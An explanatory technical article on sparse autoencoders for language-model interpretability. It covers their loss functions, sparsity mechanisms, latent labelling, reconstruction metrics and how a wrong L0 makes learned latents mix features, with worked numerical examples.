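# Sparsity, reconstruction and unexpected activations in sparse autoencoders

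## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what makes a token "unexpected"?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from one point in the language model's processing, converts it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. SAEs are useful for interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because a single entry in the long list often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal terms. Much of current practice builds on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023).

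An entry for Arabic script also switches on for some non-Arabic text and stays off for some Arabic text. The cause might be the SAE, the name someone picked for the entry, or the language model itself.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation. Most SAE work on larger models looks at the residual stream, which carries information between layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running sum, in which the vector starts as an embedding of the token and each layer adds its output.

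A single number in an activation is rarely meaningful on its own. For example, one neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model instead stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is present when the activation vector has a sizeable component along that direction. A concept that the model represents is called a feature.

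Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. With invented strengths, and leaving out most of the terms:

$$x_{\text{Canada}} \approx 4.0\,d_{\text{country}} + 2.5\,d_{\text{North America}} + 0.9\,d_{\text{starts with C}} + \dots$$

Researchers have not settled how far this picture holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week and months, which seem to lie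 on circles that need two dimensions each. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a circle could also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features. An SAE assumes the additive picture and will return a list of directions even where that picture is wrong.

A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in small artificial networks. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along the "country" direction also picks up a bit of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time.

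Interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. Suppose two features share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If they seldom occur together, a positive value nearly always means the first feature is active, and a negative value the second. Shi and colleagues show that as the features become rarer, a readout that cuts off values below zero recovers almost all the variance of both, while every linear readout misses at least half. This is the reason to look for a sparse description. In large language models, however, superposition is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also appear when a network has enough dimensions for all its features.

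### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ numbers. The SAE has a hidden layer of $m$ units, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and each unit is a latent. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, $n$ was 512 and $m$ was 4,096. Later dictionaries reach a million latents or more. The encoder computes a value for each latent, and the decoder turns those values back into an activation:

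$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero and leaves none negative. A latent is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. This has the same form as the sum for "Canada", and ideally the two sums have the same terms.

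Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In its general form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The squared error measures how much the copy differs from the original. The term $S$ grows as the description becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. Lowering one term tends to raise the other, because a copy made from fewer latents is generally less accurate. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so if the latents match concepts, it is because concepts happened to be a good way to rebuild activations from few latents.

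Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. With their dictionary of about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, roughly one latent in 800 fires on a given token. Explained variance measures the quality of the copy:

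$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. The measure counts all lost variance equally, whether or not the model uses it, so researchers often also replace the original activation with the copy as the model runs and record how much worse its predictions get.

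Four ways of enforcing sparsity come up again and again. The early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' values. The L1 penalty stands in for a count of active latents because a count gives training no slope to follow: nudging a value from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the count the same. It has the side effect of shrinking the values of latents that ought to be active. (It also obliges researchers to fix the length of each direction, or training could shrink the values, lengthen the directions and lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.)

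TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values for each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so $k$ is only the average number of active latents per token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves larger values unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

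To see how these functions differ, suppose the encoder gives these values at "Canada" before applying $\sigma$: "country" 4.0, "North America" 2.5, "starts with C" 0.9, "city" 0.2 and "verb" −1.3. ReLU leaves four latents active, including the wrong one for "city". TopK with $k = 2$ removes "city" but also "starts with C", which is true of the token. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the three correct latents. A threshold will not always separate the latents this cleanly, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) argues for JumpReLU on these grounds. When a feature is absent, the encoder's value tends to be low but is not always negative, and ReLU passes the small positive values on as false positives. Lowering the bias enough to remove them also makes every true value too small, whereas a separate threshold removes them without shrinking the true values.

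### Why "latent" and "feature" are different words

Bricken and colleagues used "feature" both for the concepts inside the model and for the units their SAE had learned, and most early papers did the same. To keep the two apart, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) switched to "latent" for the learned units in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use "latent", as does *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), but Barez and colleagues and He and colleagues still call the SAE's units features.

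Shi and colleagues justify the stricter vocabulary on the grounds that the method is supposed to establish a match between latents and features. An SAE always produces latents, whether or not they match the model's features, and using one word for both makes the match sound true by definition. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights. The shuffled model had learned nothing, but the SAE still produced latents, many of which fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "file".

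### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent a direction and a number, but no descriptive label. To write one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and the SAE, record where the latent fires and how strongly, and describe what the strongest cases have in common. The crudest method skips the description and uses the top tokens themselves as the label. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes running about 83.5 million tokens through OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and labeling each latent with the five distinct tokens that had the highest recorded values.

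More often, a second language model writes the label. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 and got descriptions such as "legal terms and court case references". In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token snippets for each latent, with the active tokens marked. This cost about 200 dollars per million latents.

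The choice of snippets affects how well a label describes a latent. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to produce concise, specific labels that describe those examples well but miss the rest of what the latent does. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations can produce labels too broad to be informative. In work by Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 described one latent as firing on the number 5 and also, at moderate to low strength, on personal names and some nouns. Someone who had seen only the strongest examples would have labeled it "the number 5" and been surprised when it fired on names.

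### Unexpected firing and missed firing

An unexpected firing is a false positive, where the latent is active on a token that doesn't fit its label, and a missed firing is a false negative, where the latent is inactive on a token that does. Both depend on the label, so a different label would give a different list of errors for the same latent.

Take an invented latent with the label "names of countries" and eight invented tokens.

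| Token | Text around it | Does the label apply? | Latent's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | She moved to Canada | yes | 6.2 | expected firing |
| Mexico | the border with Mexico | yes | 5.8 | expected firing |
| Japan | exports from Japan fell | yes | 4.9 | expected firing |
| Chad | a visa for Chad | yes | 0 | missed firing |
| turkey | roast turkey with gravy | no | 1.1 | unexpected firing |
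| the | born in the Netherlands | no | 2.3 | unexpected firing |
| apple | She ate an apple | no | 0 | expected silence |
| morning | early in the morning | no | 0 | expected silence |

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the concept. The latent fires on five tokens, three of which are country names, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The latent fires on three of the four country names, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Bricken and colleagues measure both but call them specificity and sensitivity (statisticians use "specificity" for something else).

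Half of the tokens in the table are country names, a much higher share than in ordinary text. In the training data of Bricken and colleagues, only 0.13% of tokens were in Arabic script. A latent that fired on all of those tokens and on one in a thousand of the others would classify about 99.9% of tokens correctly, but its precision would be only about 57% because the other tokens are so numerous. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for rare concepts. The latent that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script had a precision of 81%, and its precision was much higher at stronger activations. Arabic made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those with a value above 5.

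### An activation holds more than its own word

In the table's row for "the", the SAE's input is the model's activation at that token, not the word itself. By the middle of the network, that activation holds a lot besides the word. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, has added information from earlier tokens, which is how a model can tell a river bank from a savings bank. The activation also has to carry whatever the model needs to predict the next token. After "born in the", a country is likely to come next, so a latent for countries may fire one word early, on "the".

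Bricken and colleagues describe one such latent, which fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator". This explains why it also fires on "special" and "this", which can seem like errors. Like "the", both words tend to come before a noun phrase. An apparent miss can have the same explanation. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on only some apostrophes, while other latents cover those in "we'll" and "don't". It has poor recall under the label "apostrophes", but "apostrophes before an s" fits it much better.

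If the label in the table became "country names, and places where a country name is likely to come next", the firing on "the" would count as correct. Precision and recall would both be 80%, and "turkey" would remain an error. A revised label like this needs a separate check, because almost any stray firing can be explained afterwards as a prediction of something. Cunningham and colleagues checked their apostrophe latent by removing it from the activation and looking at which next tokens became less likely, and the biggest drop was for "s".

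Some latents can be described simply only by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues report one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but the text it fires on has no simple pattern. Anyone who labelled it from the highlighted words would probably find many of its firings unexpected.

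## Why does sparsity cost reconstruction accuracy?

The limit on active latents keeps some latents inactive when they would otherwise activate, even in an SAE whose dictionary is exactly right.

### A correct dictionary still loses accuracy

Suppose an activation is the sum of four features at right angles to one another, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30. The SAE has one latent for each feature, pointing in that feature's direction, and its encoder computes every strength correctly. With all four latents active, the reconstruction is perfect.

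Because the directions are at right angles, no latent can replace another, and leaving out a feature of strength $g$ adds $g^2$ to the squared error. If only three latents may be active, the best choice is to drop the weakest feature, for an error of 1. With two latents the error is at least 4 + 1 = 5, and with one it is at least 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, nearly half the total. The latents that remain active are correct in every case. But when only two may be active, anyone checking the latent for the feature of strength 2 would find that it failed to fire, even though the feature is present and the SAE has the right latent for it.

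A penalty on the number of active latents has the same effect. Each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and including a feature lowers the squared error by $g^2$, so the latent should fire only when $g^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the three strongest features stay at full strength and the weakest is left out.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks values

The L1 penalty in early SAEs charges for the size of each value instead of the number of active latents. For one feature of strength $g$, the best latent value $z$ is the one that minimises

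$$(g - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-2(g - z) + \lambda = 0$, or $z = g - \lambda/2$. Since a latent can't go below zero, the solution is

$$z = \max(0,\; g - \lambda/2).$$

The L1 penalty lowers every active latent by $\lambda/2$, and any feature with a strength of $\lambda/2$ or less disappears. With $\lambda = 2$, the strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each is off by 1, so the total squared error is 4. TopK with $k = 3$ activates the same three latents but has an error of only 1. Training with L1 still produces the less accurate reconstruction because its total loss is 4 + 2 × 6 = 16, while the TopK reconstruction's would be 1 + 2 × 9 = 19.

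Multiplying the values afterwards only partly corrects this, because the strongest feature has lost a quarter of its strength and the feature of strength 2 has lost half. A latent's strength also varies from token to token, so no single factor is right every time the latent fires.

Early evidence of shrinkage came from Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. In SAEs with 2,048 latents and an L1 penalty, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations at five of the layers, and over 99% at the last. Giving each latent its own scaling factor, without changing when it fired, cut the squared error by about 6%.

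A copy can be shorter than the original without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that any imperfect copy with the right overall scale is shorter than the original, because it lacks whatever the SAE missed. For example, a copy that misses 19% of the squared length would be 10% shorter with no shrinkage. They therefore calculate a number $\gamma$ such that dividing all the copies by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error. A value of 1 means no shrinkage. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma 7B, their L1-trained SAEs had a $\gamma$ of 0.88 at an L0 of 28 and 0.77 at an L0 of 10, so the shrinkage was real and got worse with sparsity.

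They also froze an L1-trained SAE for a one-layer model and relearned only the sizes of its values. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement they got from a new design. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a similar test, in which adjusting the values of the active latents closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The L1 penalty apparently also leads to worse choices of directions or of which latents fire.

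### Reading a sparsity-reconstruction curve

To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs of each design at the same size, with different $\lambda$ or $k$, then plot each one's error against its L0. The four-feature example gives two such curves. For L1, the table uses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest error for each number of active latents.

| Active latents | Error when active latents keep their full strength | Lowest error with L1 |
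|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | close to 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 14 | 23 |

Both errors rise as the number of active latents falls, but the L1 curve is higher. One design is a Pareto improvement over another if its curve is never higher and is lower somewhere. In real plots each point is a separately trained SAE with its own dictionary, so moving along the curve changes the dictionary directions as well as the number of active latents.

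The SAEs also need to be similar in size, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. Some training runs also fail. One of the L1-trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 7B had an L0 of 25 but did worse than another with an L0 of 21, because only 3% of its latents fired in the test. Researchers often draw the curve through the best runs and ignore the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a "knee" in the curve, a sudden bend where further latents start to add little, but consistently found a smooth curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments.

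The evidence is weak, because a single correct dictionary can also produce a smooth curve. In the four-feature example, the first latent lowers the error by 16, the second by 9, the third by 4 and the fourth by 1. There are exactly four features, but the curve has no sharp bend because their strengths taper off. If all four were equally strong, the curve would bend sharply after the fourth latent.

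A larger dictionary lowers the whole curve, but only up to a point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted a formula to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations. With $m$ latents, of which $k$ may be active, the share of variance left unexplained is approximately

$$L(m, k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-0.017 - 0.042\ln k} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

For 100,000 latents, this formula gives about 43% unexplained with 32 active latents and 31% with 256. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 16 million latents and 32 active, the total would be about 30%, so a much larger dictionary can make up for a lower $k$. The second term doesn't depend on the dictionary size $m$ and is about 20% with 32 active latents, so no dictionary would bring the total below that. Part of that remainder could be noise, or structure that a short sum of directions can't capture. The formula holds only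 when $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation.

### Measuring the damage to predictions

Squared error and explained variance don't measure how much the model uses each feature. In the earlier example of "Canada", the feature "starts with C" had a strength of 0.9. If the three listed directions are at right angles, this feature accounts for only 3.5% of their combined squared length. An SAE that left it out would still have a high explained variance, but the model would lack the feature it needed if it had to give the country's first letter.

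(There is also a nuisance in the definition. Some software divides each token's error by that token's own squared distance from the average and only then takes the mean. This gives extra weight to tokens near the average, so two published figures for "explained variance" may not be comparable.)

The more direct test, called splicing, replaces the activations with their copies as the model runs. Researchers measure the damage as the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. An increase of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of this probability over tokens has halved.

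When Cunningham and colleagues spliced an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.47. In the separate shrinkage experiments on the same model, the scaling factors that lowered squared error by 6% removed 16% of the added perplexity. Small changes in the reconstruction can evidently affect the model's predictions more than their size suggests.

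He et al. found a similar mismatch in their SAEs for Qwen3. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance, but generally reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs for the middle MLP layers, which process each token separately, explained notably less variance than those for attention outputs, but MLP SAEs as a group added less loss.

Added loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so an SAE could change the probabilities of all the other tokens without affecting it. Some researchers therefore prefer Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full sets of predictions with and without the SAE. It isn't clear that an SAE should preserve every detail of the predictions, though, because some details may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

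### How newer designs lowered the curve

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced gated SAEs in 2024. In the encoder, a gate determines which latents fire, and a separate calculation sets their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the latents' values. An additional loss term trains the gate's pre-threshold values to reconstruct the activation as well, because otherwise training would only push the gate to close.

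The paper's results for layer 20 of Gemma 7B show how large the improvement is. In the table, added loss is the increase in loss after splicing, and the original model's loss was 2.54.

| SAE | L0 | Added loss | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 10.4 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Gated | 10.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ReLU with L1 | 16.0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Gated | 15.6 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| ReLU with L1 | 27.8 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
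| Gated | 28.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

At similar L0, the Gated SAEs added about half as much loss as the L1-trained SAEs, or less, even though they had fewer latents (131,072 against 196,608). The researchers chose these sizes so that both types would use the same training compute. Another Gated SAE, with an L0 of 12.3, added 0.49 to the loss. This matched the last L1-trained SAE in the table, which had more than twice as many active latents.

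TopK achieves much the same thing more simply, by dropping the L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared SAEs with 32,768 latents and found that TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU at equal L0 and was about level with Gated. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. In tests on GPT-2 small, TopK had lower added loss than all the other designs.

JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents. Averaged over many tokens, this number changes smoothly with the threshold, because a slight increase in the threshold removes only a few borderline firings. The average therefore has a gradient that training can use, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate in the JumpReLU paper from the values very close to the threshold. Training adjusts the threshold until a borderline firing reduces the error by $\lambda$. For the four features above, the threshold would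 settle at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 2$ that is about 1.4, which removes the weakest feature and leaves the others unchanged.

"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" tested SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently added less loss than Gated SAEs, and as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. The paper calls this "a mild improvement". Most of the gain seems to have come from removing shrinkage and its side effects, and designs that had already done so had less to gain. None of these designs avoids the error in the four-feature example, where even an ideal SAE has an error of 5 if only two latents may fire.

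### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when researchers replace the activations with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Replacing the residual stream with zeros at layer 20 of Gemma 7B raises the loss from 2.54 to 19.59. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. Almost any reconstruction looks good against such a bad baseline. The first SAE in the table, with an added loss of 1.39, recovers 92% of the loss, even though the model now gives the correct token only a quarter of its former probability on geometric average.

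The percentage is also misleading when comparing different parts of a model. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 13 with zeros raises the loss by only 0.045. One L1-trained SAE there recovers 51%, but it adds only 0.022 to the loss, about a sixtieth of what the SAE that recovers 92% adds. At another site, the attention output at layer 27, an SAE with an L0 of zero recovers 121%. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. On their text, replacing that output with its average improved the predictions.

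Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues discuss these faults and suggest either using the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros or reporting the added loss directly. They point out that their comparisons would come out the same either way, because all three measures rank SAEs at any one site in the same order. "Loss recovered" can therefore show which of two SAEs does less damage at one site, but a score in the nineties doesn't mean the damage is small.

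### How much training compute is the damage worth?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a different measure, the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the spliced one. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but the spliced model's loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. An SAE that adds 0.2 to the loss cancels the gain from a tenfold increase, and one that adds 0.4 cancels the gain from a hundredfold increase. On a linear scale whose zero point is the loss of a badly damaged model, both SAEs would score close to perfect.

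Some interpretability researchers regard this as a serious problem for SAEs. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, they guessed that most other SAEs of the time would make a model perform as if it had been trained with only 1% to 10% of its compute, or even less. That estimate is for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires several at once. They also worry that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of the features and still add only a fraction of a unit to the loss, because a large model with most of its internal structure destroyed might still predict many common words correctly.

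Some researchers accept the damage but question the conversion, which requires a scaling curve that fits the model in question. Such a curve is often hard to find, so some prefer to report the added loss. Others reply that an SAE can be useful for a particular task even if it makes the whole model much worse, and that performance on such tasks is the better test. Even the critics grant that accuracy isn't enough, because the model's own neurons or coordinates reproduce an activation perfectly but are not sparse and are rarely interpretable.

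The compute figure is a good corrective to "loss recovered", but it doesn't measure how many features are missing or identify which latents are wrong. Matching the performance of a model trained with 10% of the compute doesn't mean that the copy contains 10% of the features. In the four-feature example, the copy with an error of 5 came from two latents that were both exactly right. But if GPT-4 predicts text this much worse from the copy, the active latents together can't be a complete account of what it was using.

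*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still describes the loss after splicing as significantly higher than the original model's, citing the GPT-4 figure as an example. He et al. (2026) found that the drop in performance depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and gradually improved in later layers. They suggest that features mix more strongly in those early layers, but didn't test this.

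### Two assumptions behind the curve

Researchers who choose an SAE from a sparsity-reconstruction curve assume that, of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with the lower reconstruction error is better. They also assume that every low L0 is equally valid, so they can pick whichever suits them. There were reasons to doubt both assumptions even before experiments on synthetic data, where the true L0 is known, contradicted them.

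*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an extreme counterexample to the first assumption. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would have an L0 of 1 and no error, the best possible position on the plot, but it would be useless because its latents would list the activations without showing what any two of them have in common.

An experiment in the Gated SAE paper bears on the second. The researchers kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a search algorithm that looks for a good combination of a given number of latents, so they could test a dictionary at a different L0 from the one used in training. When only 10 latents could be active, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at an L0 of about 10. If any low L0 were as good as another, the dictionaries trained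 at about 10 should have done at least as well.

The researchers caution that this could be an artefact, since L1-trained SAEs have many very weak activations that inflate their L0. Among Gated SAEs, the best dictionary came from a run with an L0 of only 20 to 30. But if the result is real, training at a very low L0 produced worse directions, even for use at that level of sparsity.

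## What happens to the latents when too few or too many may fire?

The directions in the four-feature example stayed fixed, but a real SAE learns its own directions at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (ICML 2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with an L0 far from that value learns the wrong dictionary.

### Five features and a slightly low limit

Their clearest evidence comes from synthetic activations, which they made by adding up features they had chosen. The smallest model has five features at right angles to one another. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two features on average, which is the true L0. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), which are uncorrelated with one another.

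A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. A second SAE had an L0 of 1.8, a fractional value that is possible because BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features. This SAE started from the correct dictionary, so training moved it away from the right answer.

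When they reversed the correlation, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same four latents gained a negative component of feature 0. Negative correlation may be more worrying, because most pairs of concepts in language seldom occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of "Harry Potter". Such a latent would respond too weakly to a French poem about Harry Potter, and might miss it.

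Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation, and there was none at zero correlation. It also increased as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features, and the researchers gave up trying to measure the mixing systematically.

### Fifty features, and a wrong SAE with the better score

The larger model has 50 features, some much more common than others, with random positive and negative correlations. Its true L0 is 11.

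| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features, correctly |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, and the rest mix features |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88. The SAE trained at the same L0, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73.

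The higher figure is about as expected. An average input has 11 features with strengths near 1, so an SAE that correctly represents five of them omits six, each adding about 1 to the squared error. A mixed latent can supply part of a missing feature along with its own.

At the low L0 values they compared, the trained SAE had lower error than the perfect dictionary, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the features. A sparsity-reconstruction curve would therefore rank a perfect dictionary below a bad one. Some improvements on such a curve do correct real faults, as removing shrinkage does, for instance, but the curve can't distinguish them from gains due to mixing.

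### A worked example with two features

An invented example shows why mixing features in a latent can reduce reconstruction error. Two features, each of strength 1, point at right angles. Each occurs alone on 10% of inputs, both occur together on another 10%, and the other 70% contain neither. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire per input. Each latent's value is the component of the activation along that latent's direction, and the latent with the larger value fires.

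If each latent points exactly along its own feature, the autoencoder reconstructs inputs with one feature without error. On inputs with both features, it leaves one out, so the error is 1. These inputs occur with probability 0.1, so the expected error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Now tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ toward the second feature and leave the second latent alone. The first latent fits its own feature a little less well, with an error of $\sin^2\theta$ when that feature occurs alone. On inputs with both features its error is $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error becomes

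$$0.1\,\left[\sin^2\theta + 1 - \sin 2\theta\right],$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, at an angle of about 32 degrees. The error there is about 0.038, a little over a third of what the correct dictionary gives.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error, correct latents | Error, first latent tilted | Value of the tilted latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 10% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
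| Second feature only | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 1.38 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On inputs with only the second feature, the tilted first latent has a value of 0.53. This does no harm if only one latent can fire per input, because the second latent has a value of 1 and fires instead. But a trained BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold, and if that threshold were 0.5, both latents would fire. Someone who had labelled the first latent after the first feature would see it fire on tokens where that feature is absent. These tokens would account for a third of its firings, so its precision would be 67%.

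A threshold of 0.6 would remove these errors without removing any correct firings, so a tilted direction doesn't always lead to unexpected firing. But this fix depends on the features having constant strength. If the second feature sometimes had a strength of 2, the tilted latent would reach 1.05 on it, higher than the 0.85 it reaches on its own feature.

### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two general results of this kind. In the first, there are two features and the SAE may fire one latent per input. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them. The second result covers any number of features and any limit $K$. If some inputs have more than $K$ active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it lowers the error.

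The proof of the second result takes a correct dictionary and tilts latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ toward feature $j$. What this does to the error depends on the input:

- If latent $i$ fires, feature $j$ is present and latent $j$ doesn't make the limit, the tilted latent supplies some of the missing feature. The error falls by about $2\varepsilon\,m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features.
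- If latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent, or latent $j$ also fires, the tilt adds an error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.
- If latent $i$ doesn't fire, nothing changes.

For a small enough tilt, a gain proportional to $\varepsilon$ outweighs a cost proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In the two-feature example, tilting the latent by 6 degrees saves about 0.020 on inputs with both features and costs about 0.001 on inputs with only the first. With $A$ for the first kind of input, the slope of the expected error at the correct dictionary is

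$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

The condition is about individual inputs, whereas the true L0 is an average. Inputs in the two-feature example have only 0.4 active features on average, well under the limit of one latent, but the limit still does damage because some inputs have two. By the same reasoning, a TopK SAE whose $k$ equals the true L0 would still be too restricted on every input with more features than average. BatchTopK can give those inputs extra latents, which is probably why it recovered the features exactly at 2 and at 11. (The researchers expect their findings to apply to TopK but didn't test it separately.)

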